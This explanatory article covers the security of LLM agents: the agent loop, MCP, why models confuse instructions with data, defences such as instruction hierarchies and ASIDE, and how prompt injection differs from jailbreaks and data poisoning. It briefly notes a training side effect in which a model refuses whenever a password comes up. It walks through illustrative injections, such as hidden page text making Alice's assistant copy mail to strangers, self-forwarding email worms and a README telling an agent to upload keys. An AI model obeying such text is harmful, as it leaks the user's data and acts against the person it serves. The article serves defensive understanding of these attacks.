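# Security weaknesses of LLM-based agents, and why agency amplifies them

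## How an LLM agent turns text into actions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, who decides what to do with it. In an LLM-based agent, a program reads the model's output and performs any action it names, such as fetching a web page or sending a message. The program then gives the result back to the model, which produces its next output. Companies now sell such agents for writing software, operating web browsers and handling office correspondence.

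Agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them. The most important one for security is that a model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as a single stretch of text, so a sentence in the web page can change what the model produces next. Security researchers call an attack that uses such a sentence a prompt injection. It can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent mail a private file to the attacker or run a command on the user's computer. The extent of the damage depends on the software that connects the model's text to the outside world, which is fairly simple.

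### The definition and the loop

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as "a software system that iteratively prompts a model", processes the outputs (for example, by calling a function with the inputs the model gave) and returns the results to the model "as a part of its next prompt". Memory and planning are optional. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes planning central to its definition. Its *Agent SDK overview* reserves the word "agent" for applications that determine on their own which steps a task needs and use tools to carry them out. The NIST definition is more useful for security because it identifies the two features an attacker needs: a model that reads results and a program that acts on what the model writes.

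Three borderline cases clarify the definition of an agent. A chatbot with a search function is an agent, since the search results go back into the model's next prompt. A script that shows each incoming invoice to a model once and files it under the label the model produces is not an agent, because nothing returns to the model. A hostile invoice can still fool the script, but the only harm is one wrong label. A chatbot is also not an agent when a person copies its commands into a terminal and pastes the results back, because the software needs the person to complete the loop.

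Developers call the program around the model the harness. Each cycle begins when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments ("get_weather", with "New York" as the location). The harness parses and executes the call, using the passwords and permissions it holds. The model has no direct access to the disk or the network. The harness then adds the call and its output to the history and starts the next cycle. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the cycle repeats until the task is complete, which in practice means until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic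 says a quick question takes two or three cycles and a complex programming task can take dozens of tool calls. OpenAI says in an account of its coding agent Codex that a single turn can include hundreds.

Write H(t) for the history at step t, a(t) for the model's call and o(t) for the output that comes back. Then

H(t+1) = H(t) · a(t) · o(t)

where the dot means "followed by". The model computes a(t) from H(t), and the tool computes o(t) from a(t). Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, use nearly the same formula, leaving out the call, and point out that the output joins the history "without safety verification". The formula contains no step at which anything inspects o(t). And since the history only grows, a web page that enters at step 2 is still there at step 40, unless the harness has trimmed it, and it can bear on every call in between.

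A harness can check the form of a tool's output. For example, a weather service may declare that its result has a number called "temperature" and a string called "conditions", and the harness can reject anything else. But the string can still contain any sentence. Text also reaches the model when a tool call fails. If a tool rejects a booking because the departure date is in the past, the harness usually passes the error message to the model so that it can correct the date in the next call.

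The harness and the model are separate parts, and developers can change either alone. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes a harness that works with models other than OpenAI's own. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against crediting the model with what the whole system does. Their example is SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose designers showed that better commands for searching and editing files improve results without a change of model. Risk also depends on the harness as well as the model, because a harness can give a weak model broad credentials or prevent a very capable one from taking any action.

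### Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice has an assistant with four tools, which let it read her mail, read her files, fetch web pages and send mail in her name. Her colleague Bob has written to ask when Thursday's workshop starts and whether he can park there. Alice types a single request, asking the assistant to answer Bob's questions about the workshop.

| Step | Tool call from the model | Output that the harness appends | Who wrote the output |
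|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail from Bob | Bob's message, with his two questions | Bob |
| 2 | Read the file with the workshop plan | Start at 9.30; the venue's web address | Alice |
| 3 | Fetch the venue's page | The page, with a line on visitor parking | The venue's web editor |
| 4 | Send mail to Bob with both answers | Confirmation that the message has gone | The mail server |

On the fifth pass the model produces no tool call, only a sentence for Alice that Bob has his answer, and the loop ends.

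Alice made one decision here. The model's output determined everything else: which message, file and page to open, what to write, and whom to send it to. She never mentioned parking or the venue's website. The question about parking came from Bob's message, and the web address came from the file. This is what she wants from an assistant, since one that disregarded the content of Bob's mail could not answer it. By step 4, though, the history contains text from the developer, Alice, Bob and a web editor she has never met, and the model computes the outgoing message from all of it. The model copied Bob's address in that message from the history. The harness can confirm that the string has the form of an address, but nothing in the basic loop confirms that it is the address Alice had in mind.

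### Plans, memory, other models and a common plug

Real agents add parts to this loop. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planners, which break a task into steps, from actors, which carry them out by calling tools. In a simple agent, one model does both jobs, as in Alice's case. Larger systems use separate models, and some divide the work among specialised agents that pass messages to one another.

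The history serves as an agent's memory within one task. A model accepts only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness of a long-running agent has to manage what stays in that window. The harness saves anything that should outlast the task, such as Alice's preference for short replies, in a store and retrieves entries from it later.

Planning, memory and other models change the formula only a little. A plan is a model output that stays in the history, a stored memory re-enters the context as text, and another model's answer arrives like any other tool output. But each addition gives text another way into the context, and sometimes lets it persist after Alice closes the program.

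Agents increasingly connect to tools through a common standard. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 so that a service could offer its functions once, in one format, to any agent. The Model Context Protocol documentation compares it to a USB-C port. Alice's mail provider, for instance, could run an MCP server that offers "read mail" and "send mail". The harness first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, the arguments it takes and a description in ordinary language, written by whoever runs the server. The harness adds this text to the context so that the model can produce suitable calls. When the model produces one, the harness forwards it to the server and adds the result to the history.

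Since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions, and a server that needs to keep track of something across calls does so through the model. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a shopping basket. The server returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to copy it into each later call. *Tools* adds that the identifier gives no permission by itself, so an authenticated server should check the caller's rights on every call.

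In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that supported MCP, and reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. The July 2026 release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads at close to half a billion a month. These are the project's own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of how many people use agents because automated builds also download software. The list of products is better evidence of adoption. Because competing companies support the same standard, any tool provider, including a malicious one, can reach all of their agents through one interface.

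### From ReAct to the agents of late 2026

The agent loop predates most agent products. In ReAct, a method introduced in 2022, a model alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations from its environment, so each observation can change the next action. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, made the idea widely known by letting a model pursue a goal through a chain of subtasks it generated itself.

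Early agents completed far fewer computer tasks than humans did. Zhu and Cai note that in the original study of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for humans. On OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, the best configuration stayed below 12.2%, while humans reached 72.4%. Developers later reported large gains for agents that use a computer through its screen, but acknowledged that these agents still needed human oversight.

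Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code now work in a programmer's own files and terminal. Browser agents such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet became ordinary consumer products in 2025. Other agents work inside office and business software. In the MCP release notes, Austin Parker of the monitoring company Honeycomb says agents make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on its service.

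The security risks of these products differ mostly because their environments differ. Kim and colleagues observe that a web agent reads whatever strangers have put online, which exposes it to injection and data theft, while the main danger with a coding agent is that it runs commands it should not. An agent that operates a computer's whole graphical interface can reach nearly every application on it. Alice's assistant is a small office agent that also does some of what a web agent does.

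### Which decisions the model makes

An agent's autonomy can be defined fairly precisely by which decisions a person still makes. Zhu and Cai order systems by how much authority the user delegates, from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly.

At the lower end, the model only gives advice. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Rafael Granados complains that the user of a model without tools has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email themselves, one step at a time. This is slow, but it means a person looks at each action before it happens.

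When a call requires approval, the harness shows it to the user and waits before executing it. If Alice's assistant had required approval for outgoing mail, the model would still have chosen the file, the web page, the wording and the recipient, and Alice would have decided only whether to send the message. The database company Supabase similarly plans to have its MCP tools ask the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data. Without any approval step, the harness executes every call immediately, as in the trace above, and the user decides only what to ask for.

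The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does not require this or prescribe how to involve the user, so a developer can build an agent that never pauses for approval.

Many harnesses mix these arrangements, so the degree of autonomy varies by tool within a single agent. A common compromise lets the agent read freely but requires approval before it changes anything. This is less safe than it sounds, because fetching a web page sends the requested address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain data. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that leak a user's information this way.

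### Some terms from computer security

Security engineers describe harm by the property an attack breaks. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read data, so showing Alice's contracts to strangers would violate it. Integrity means that unauthorized people can't change data or make the system act wrongly. A reply that gives Bob a false starting time would violate it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and a message that traps the assistant in an endless series of calls would violate that.

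A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker can write anything into a tool's output but cannot see the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation or the model's internal parameters. Kim and colleagues would class this as an external adversary, which is the most constrained attacker they consider and a highly realistic one. They also consider hostile users, and insiders who can tamper with the model or its memory. An external attacker has very modest powers against Alice. They can send her an email, as anyone with an email account can, or publish a web page that her assistant might fetch. They do not have her password and cannot alter the harness.

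A trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and where a designer would normally place a check. For Alice's assistant, the boundary lies between the agent and the outside sources it reads. Bob's message crosses it at step 1, and the venue's page crosses it at step 3. Both are then in the same sequence of text as Alice's request.

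## Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model behind Alice's assistant receives text from both Alice and the editor of the venue's website, but only Alice may tell the assistant what to do. Current models have learned to treat the two sources differently and often do so, but no mechanism enforces the distinction.

### One sequence of tokens

Software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the embedding depends only on the token, so "send" has the same embedding in Alice's request and on a stranger's web page. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, points out that the same layers then process every token, regardless of how trustworthy its source is.

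The software that assembles the model's input uses special tokens, called role markers, to show where the developer's instructions, the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends. But the model represents each marker as an embedding, as it does every other token. The markers have an effect only because developers train models to respond to text inside user markers as a request and to text inside tool markers as information.

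Attention, the central operation of these networks, shows why the markers do not bind the model. It computes new numbers for each position in the sequence as a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum according to who wrote the text:

new value = Σ (weight × value) over trusted positions + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted positions

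When the model is about to write to Bob, the venue's parking rules reach the message through the second sum. A hostile sentence on the same page would reach it the same way. The markers can influence the weights, but nothing sets the second sum to zero. If it were always zero, the model could not use a web page at all.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly role markers affect a model's internal processing. They put identical passages of web text between different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed messages written by real users between tool markers. If the markers governed the model's processing, the probe should have classified these messages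 as tool output. In four open models, it assigned "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" at most 20%.

So these models internally represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text that comes from one. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, Ye and colleagues found that the attack worked more often the more strongly the probe classified the injected command as user text, which suggests that the pattern the probe detects is relevant to behaviour. They tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

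### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Software engineers have met a similar problem before. Many programs look things up in a database by writing a query in a language called SQL. An old mail program might find the messages from one sender by pasting whatever name the user typed into this query:

```
SELECT subject FROM mail
WHERE sender = 'NAME'
```

If the user types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database takes "O" for the name and tries to read the rest as SQL, which produces an error. An attacker can type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, and then the database runs it. This is SQL injection, and it can let a stranger read or alter an entire database through a search box. The cure changes the second line:

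```
SELECT subject FROM mail
WHERE sender = ?
```

The program sends this parameterised query and passes the name separately. The database parses the query before it compares the name, apostrophe included, with the senders in the table, so no name can change the query.

A language model's interface may let a developer send instructions and tool results in separate fields. But the software behind the interface joins the fields into one sequence before the model processes them.

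*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A parser uses SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but English has no grammar of that kind. The same sentence, "Please send me the workshop plan", is an instruction when Alice types it, a fact about what Bob wants when it appears in his mail, and text to translate if Alice has asked for a translation of that mail.

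In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* says that many web security specialists assume the two problems are alike, and that this can undermine their defences. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model has no such internal distinction and only predicts the "next token". On this view, training a model to favour instructions, or highlighting the data for it, is an attempt to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

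David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged outsider can always trick into misusing its privileges. Designers should therefore limit what the model can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The NCSC sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, but it offers no proof.

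Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with computer memory, which also holds code and data together. Attackers once got processors to run data as code by overflowing a program's buffers. Part of the remedy was hardware that marks regions of memory as not executable. They expect a comparable separation inside models to help. Hardware can block execution because it is a distinct operation in a processor. Such a separation is difficult in a model, because the model performs the same computation on a sentence whether the sentence ends up as information or as a command.

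### A measure of separation

A model can mistake data for instructions even when nobody is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated mail program in which the model was instructed to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. In one message, a colleague planning a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt. The model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3, produced a call that sent the confirmation.

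To measure how often such things happen, they treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, whose output is a probability distribution over replies. They add a third text x, called the probe (here a small task, not a classifier), and compare what the model does when x stands in the data with what it does when x stands in the instruction:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

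D measures how far apart two distributions are, the plus sign joins two texts, and E averages over many triples (s, d, x). The score would be zero for a model that pasted its two inputs together, since it would behave identically in both cases, and high for a model that carried out x only when x appeared in the instruction.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a real model, because the set of possible replies is too large. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes whose answers contain a word that shows the model carried them out. In one item, the instruction is to classify the mood of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the text ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to classify. The practical score is the share of probes that a model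 does not carry out when they appear in the data, counting only those it carries out when they appear in the instruction. The test has 9,160 items.

| Models and measure | No help | Best prompt found | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, separation | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4, probes carried out in the instruction | 83.3% | 96.6% | not tested |
| Seven open models, average separation | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
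| Seven open models, average share of probes carried out in the instruction | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) made the open models separate instructions from data well, but they also carried out fewer of the instructions they were meant to follow. Greater capability did not by itself improve separation. Without help, the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% and GPT-4 scored 20.8%.

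The first column probably overstates the problem, because the test put the data in the user's message and developers train models to do what users ask. GPT-4's 95.3% is also open to doubt, because GPT-4 helped to write the test, and it still carried out hundreds of probes it should have left alone. A larger limitation for security is that the probes are innocent questions. A high score shows that a model can usually tell instructions from data in ordinary text, but gives little information about how it handles text that an attacker has refined until it works.

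### Delimiters, hierarchies and rotated embeddings

The simplest defence is to put delimiters around untrusted text and tell the model that everything between them is data. David C accepts that this makes injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. If the delimiters are ordinary text, a hostile page can include a closing delimiter so that whatever follows appears to be outside the data. Developers can prevent this by reserving markers that only their own software can insert. But the results from Ye and colleagues suggest that an attacker does not need to forge a marker, because imitating a user's style is already quite effective.

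Instruction-hierarchy training tries to make the markers count for more. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and OpenAI's current version ranks the model provider's system message first, then the application developer, the user and, last, the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B(0) be the set of all possible replies, and let C(i) be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

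B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if any reply is left, and B(i) = B(i−1) otherwise.

Each role narrows the choice of replies, unless its instructions conflict with those above it, in which case the model ignores them. Suppose Alice asks the model to reply to Bob, and the venue's page contains a command to send a copy to a third address. The model can do both, so the instructions do not conflict, and the rule taken literally has the model follow the page's command. The developer can prevent this with a general ban on following instructions in tool output, but such a broad ban causes other problems.

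To train the rule into a model, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a top-level instruction, such as not revealing a PIN, and had a second model write lower-ranked messages meant to make the model violate it. A small program checked each reply, and the model being trained received a reward when it obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Across 16 tests, the share of GPT-5-Mini's replies that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. However, a model can easily learn the wrong lesson from this training, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Without the examples designed to discourage this, the model scored 0.613 instead of 0.773 for helpfulness on safety-related requests.

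*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) focuses on the type of conflict in the training data. Of its 15,850 training pairs, 9,544 set one whole goal against another, and the rest involve constraints, for instance on the form of a reply. Conflicts between goals are closer to an injection, since an attacker usually wants the model to do a different task.

Models differ widely in how they resolve conflicts between system and user messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting demands about format, wording and style in the two messages. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others the placement of the demand made no difference. Within the Gemma-4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user message, although its activations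 already indicated which demand would prevail. Altering those activations directly raised how often it followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, in an experiment on only four conflicts. Training can evidently shift a model's preference a long way towards either message.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself so that instructions and data no longer share the same embeddings. It takes the numbers in each data token's embedding in pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). "Send" in an instruction and "send" in a document are then different inputs from the first layer on. No text can imitate the rotation, because the surrounding software applies it according to where the text came from. The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks.

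In six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the separation score was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in the same models using delimiters. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one injection benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. One model followed injected instructions almost twice as often when the injected text had the unrotated embedding, which is good evidence that the rotation itself produces the effect.

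Attacks still succeeded. The rotation marks which tokens are data, but the network has to learn from training how to use that information. ASIDE's tests cover only single exchanges, not the long histories of an agent. *Heads of Security* (2026) explores another architectural change, learned gates on the model's attention.

### The argument that the flaw is inherent

The evidence so far could describe a young technology with a defect that engineers will remove. Many researchers hold the stronger view that the defect comes with the design. Their argument has four premises:

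1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. Learned behaviour, and not an enforced rule, decides which text acts as an instruction.
3. An adversary can search for inputs on which the learned behaviour fails.
4. A useful agent must let what it reads affect what it does.

The model alone therefore cannot guarantee that untrusted text will not take control. A whole system may or may not be able to guarantee this, and attacks do not necessarily succeed often.

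Today's standard models receive instructions and data through a single channel, but designers could change this. ASIDE already gives data a separate representation, and Pant and colleagues list more radical options, such as separate networks for trusted and untrusted text with a narrow interface between them. Single-channel models can also still retain some information about where text came from. In the ASIDE study, a classifier could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens in ordinary models, but only after several layers. The shared channel makes it possible for a model to confuse instructions with data, and how often it does so depends on what it has learned.

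The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about learned behaviour, and Pant and colleagues have tried to prove a version of it. They require the model to make the same security decisions, such as whether to allow a tool call, for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. Any message has a practically unlimited number of equivalent forms, including paraphrases, translations and odd encodings. Training covers only a finite number of these, so correct behaviour on them does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

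This result is sound as a statement about guarantees, but the paper sometimes claims more. Its proof concludes that the requirement fails on an untested text, but shows only that training does not rule out a failure. A network can behave correctly on inputs it has never seen, and usually does. The requirement is also an odd proxy for resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every injected command, however worded, would satisfy it. In the paper's small experiment, two open models refused all five hostile requests. The result also doesn't cover designs that separate trusted from untrusted text by construction, among which Pant and colleagues count ASIDE. Yet ASIDE models still follow some injections. Even if an attacker cannot forge the label that marks text as trusted or untrusted, a model that learns how to respond to the label can still respond wrongly.

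One experiment directly supports the idea that attackers can find a model's errors by searching for them. Guo and colleagues froze their improved model and trained another model to attack it, and the attacks succeeded more often as training went on. Defenders do have some advantages. An external attacker usually cannot see the rest of the context, and David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give early warning. But an attacker who can buy access to the same model, or download it, can do most of the refining in private.

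Alice's errand showed why content must be able to affect actions. Pant and colleagues say that a rule against any influence from untrusted text would exclude ordinary question answering. A more promising rule would let content supply facts but not change goals or permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* expects roughly this of a mature solution. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a false address on a contact page could send Alice's reply to the wrong person.

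The hardest case is when a user tells a coding agent to follow a software project's README, the file that explains how to install it. The user wants the agent to run the commands in the file, so an agent that ignores every instruction in a file cannot do the job. But if the agent treats the file as though the user had written it, the file's author gains all the user's authority, including access to any passwords on the machine.

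The README's author chooses the commands even if we treat the user's sentence as the instruction and the README as data that the agent consults to carry it out. ASIDE would treat them this way, since it assumes that external files always count as data. The description is reasonable, but it doesn't protect anyone from a malicious README. Similarly, a parameterised query stores a dangerous value in a database harmlessly, but the value still does harm if another program later runs it as code.

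A limit on how much the user delegated would help. "Follow the README" plausibly covers whatever the installation needs, but it does not cover uploading the user's keys just because the file lists that as step 4. Someone or something has to judge what an installation normally involves. If the model does, its context includes any reasons the README's writer chose to supply. Coding agents face this problem every day. Developers give them standing orders in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examines how well the agents comply. These files are supposed to have authority, so a blanket ban on obeying files would break the product. Most agents people want therefore have to let content affect their actions, although a designer can give this up for a narrow task.

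### Rare errors and gullible people

Making errors rare is enough to deal with accidents, but not attacks. Few users will mind if a model misreads one harmless web page in ten thousand. Attackers, however, design pages to cause errors, and they can try again. When Guo and colleagues paid people to break their improved model, about 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but the testers made about 52 attempts per task on average and broke 11.7% of the tasks. Some of the progress may also be less solid than it looks. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks, which leaves them exposed to unfamiliar ones and makes them suspicious of legitimate requests that look similar.

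Whether a low attack success rate is enough depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. It is enough if the worst outcome is a wrong answer about parking, but not if the attacker gets Alice's contracts.

The other common reply is that people are gullible too. Ye and colleagues note that a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, while the same request from a stranger may be a disaster, and clerks do sometimes pay the stranger. Models also seem to share the human weakness for status. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cites earlier work in which models responded more to claims of authority and expertise than to formal priority markers.

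Clerks can be deceived too, but that does not make a model safe to rely on. A clerk who doubts a message can phone the manager, while a model has only the text in its context unless someone has given it another way to check. A fraudster also has to deceive each clerk separately, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights, so a text that works against one assistant has a good chance of working against many others. Companies also back up the clerk's judgement by requiring a second signature for large payments, which the bank enforces however convincing a fraudulent letter is.

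## What counts as prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text written by someone without the authority to instruct a model-based system changes what that system does. Authority comes from the writer's role, so Alice and the developer have it, but the editor of the venue's website does not.

People also use the term "prompt injection" for several other model failures. Some of the confusion arose because the first injections looked rather different from the ones that now threaten agents.

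### The origin of the term

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published several prompts in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating, but GPT-3 still printed the taunt.

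A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". He named it after SQL injection because developers were building GPT-3 products by pasting strangers' text into their own prompts. At first he hoped for an equivalent of parameterised queries, but by April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models then available.

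Others had noticed the problem earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes a report that the company made privately on 3 May 2022 and published only that September. A Twitter user also asked about a "prompt-injection attack" on services built on GPT-3 in the same month, but Willison's post popularized the name.

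The victim of these early attacks was usually the developer. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and, in one case, to threaten the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot could do little except tweet.

### Direct and indirect injection

In February 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues described a more dangerous form, which they named indirect prompt injection, in a paper called *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker can leave text in a web page or an email, without interacting with the system directly, and wait for the system to read it while doing a task for someone else. The victim is typically the user whose task the system was doing.

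They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was already in public use, and on applications they built with GPT-4. The security course *Prompt injection* lists data theft, self-propagating "worms" and behaviour close to arbitrary code execution among their demonstrations. In Alice's case, a hostile email could steal data by getting her assistant to include a private detail in a message to the attacker. A worm would be an email that gets the assistant to forward it to Alice's contacts, whose own assistants then read it. The attack resembles code execution because whoever writes the retrieved text can influence which functions the application calls next.

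The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues adopted the division into direct and indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as Goodside did, while in an indirect one, the text arrives in content the system reads. For a personal agent, indirect injection matters far more, since Alice gains nothing by attacking an assistant that already does what she asks. Direct injection still matters when an agent has powers its user lacks. For example, a customer might persuade an online shop's support agent to issue a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

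Usage has since shifted towards the indirect form. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes a definition by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, in which attackers "hide malicious instructions in websites, emails, or other sources". This definition excludes Goodside's original example. The NCSC uses the term for the vulnerability rather than the attack on it. In its definition, developers make the mistake of combining their own instructions with untrusted content and then trusting the response as though a firm boundary had separated the two.

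### Why a jailbreak is something else

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. Many people also call this prompt injection, and Willison (2024) objected to that usage. He says a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas an injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. If no trusted and untrusted text has been joined, he argues, there is no prompt injection. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* keeps his distinction.

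This is why he said the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking by including it under direct prompt injection. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, by the vendor Pillar Security, two other standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks, also treat jailbreaking as a form of injection. Pillar Security sees some logic in this because both attacks rely on crafted inputs, but warns that it can hide differences that matter to anyone choosing a defence. Sander Schulhoff once held NIST's view, but explains in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that a public discussion with Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind.

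Willison's position is stronger because the two attacks have different victims and need different remedies. The person who types a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, whereas an injected agent acts against the person it is working for, often by doing something that models shouldn't refuse in general. For example, sending Alice's workshop plan to a colleague is harmless, but an injected agent might send it to a stranger because of instructions on a web page. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to prevent injection. A model with no safety training would have no restrictions for a jailbreak to bypass, but it would still be open to injection.

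Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, but neither is a special case of the other. If a developer tells a support agent to keep its instructions secret and a customer gets it to reveal them, the customer has both jailbroken the agent and injected it, because the customer's text overrode the developer's. An indirect injection can also contain a jailbreak if the attacker wants the agent to do something the model would normally refuse.

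### Poisoned training data, mistakes and false facts

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data, and training builds their effect into the weights. The model can then misbehave without the attacker's text in its context. A prompt injection doesn't change the weights and works only while its text is in the context. Deleting a hostile email therefore removes the injection it contains, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. An injection saved in an agent's memory can last as long as a poisoned model does, but it still works by re-entering the context, and deleting the memory entry removes it.

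An agent's own mistakes are not prompt injection, because no attacker is involved. For example, Alice may know two people called Bob, and her assistant may write to the wrong one. An error reported by Zverev and colleagues is harder to classify. Their simulated mail program confirmed receipt of a message it should only have summarised. This was not an attack, because the sender meant no harm, but an attacker could have exploited the same error.

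The hardest case to classify is a false statement that contains no instruction. Suppose the venue's page wrongly lists parking as free, and Alice's assistant tells Bob so. A stranger's text has changed what the system did, and the stranger may have intended that. The definition at the start of this section, read literally, would count this as prompt injection, but it would then cover every successful lie, and no agent that reads the web could avoid the problem.

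The definition should therefore include only text that has its effect by acting as an instruction. One way to apply this restriction is to ask what an agent would have done if it used outside content only as information and never obeyed it. Such an agent would still have repeated the false claim about parking, so the claim is misinformation. It would not have obeyed a hidden command to tell Bob that parking is free, so the command is an injection, even though Bob receives the same wrong answer in both cases.

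A sentence phrased as a statement can still be a prompt injection. "Assistants copy all replies to this address" is one, because its only purpose is to make an assistant do something. "Our new address is ..." may be false, but it is not an injection, because supplying an address is what a contact page is for. The remedy for a false address is to check it against another source, as a person would.

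### The same sentence in different contexts

Whether text counts as an injection depends on its context as well as its wording, as with the README that a user tells a coding agent to follow. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the similar example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address listed in it. An agent that sends the report has obeyed an injection if the user wanted only a summary, but not if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The sender can matter too. An email that asks for details of a company's flotation can be routine if it comes from a colleague but hostile if it comes from an outsider.

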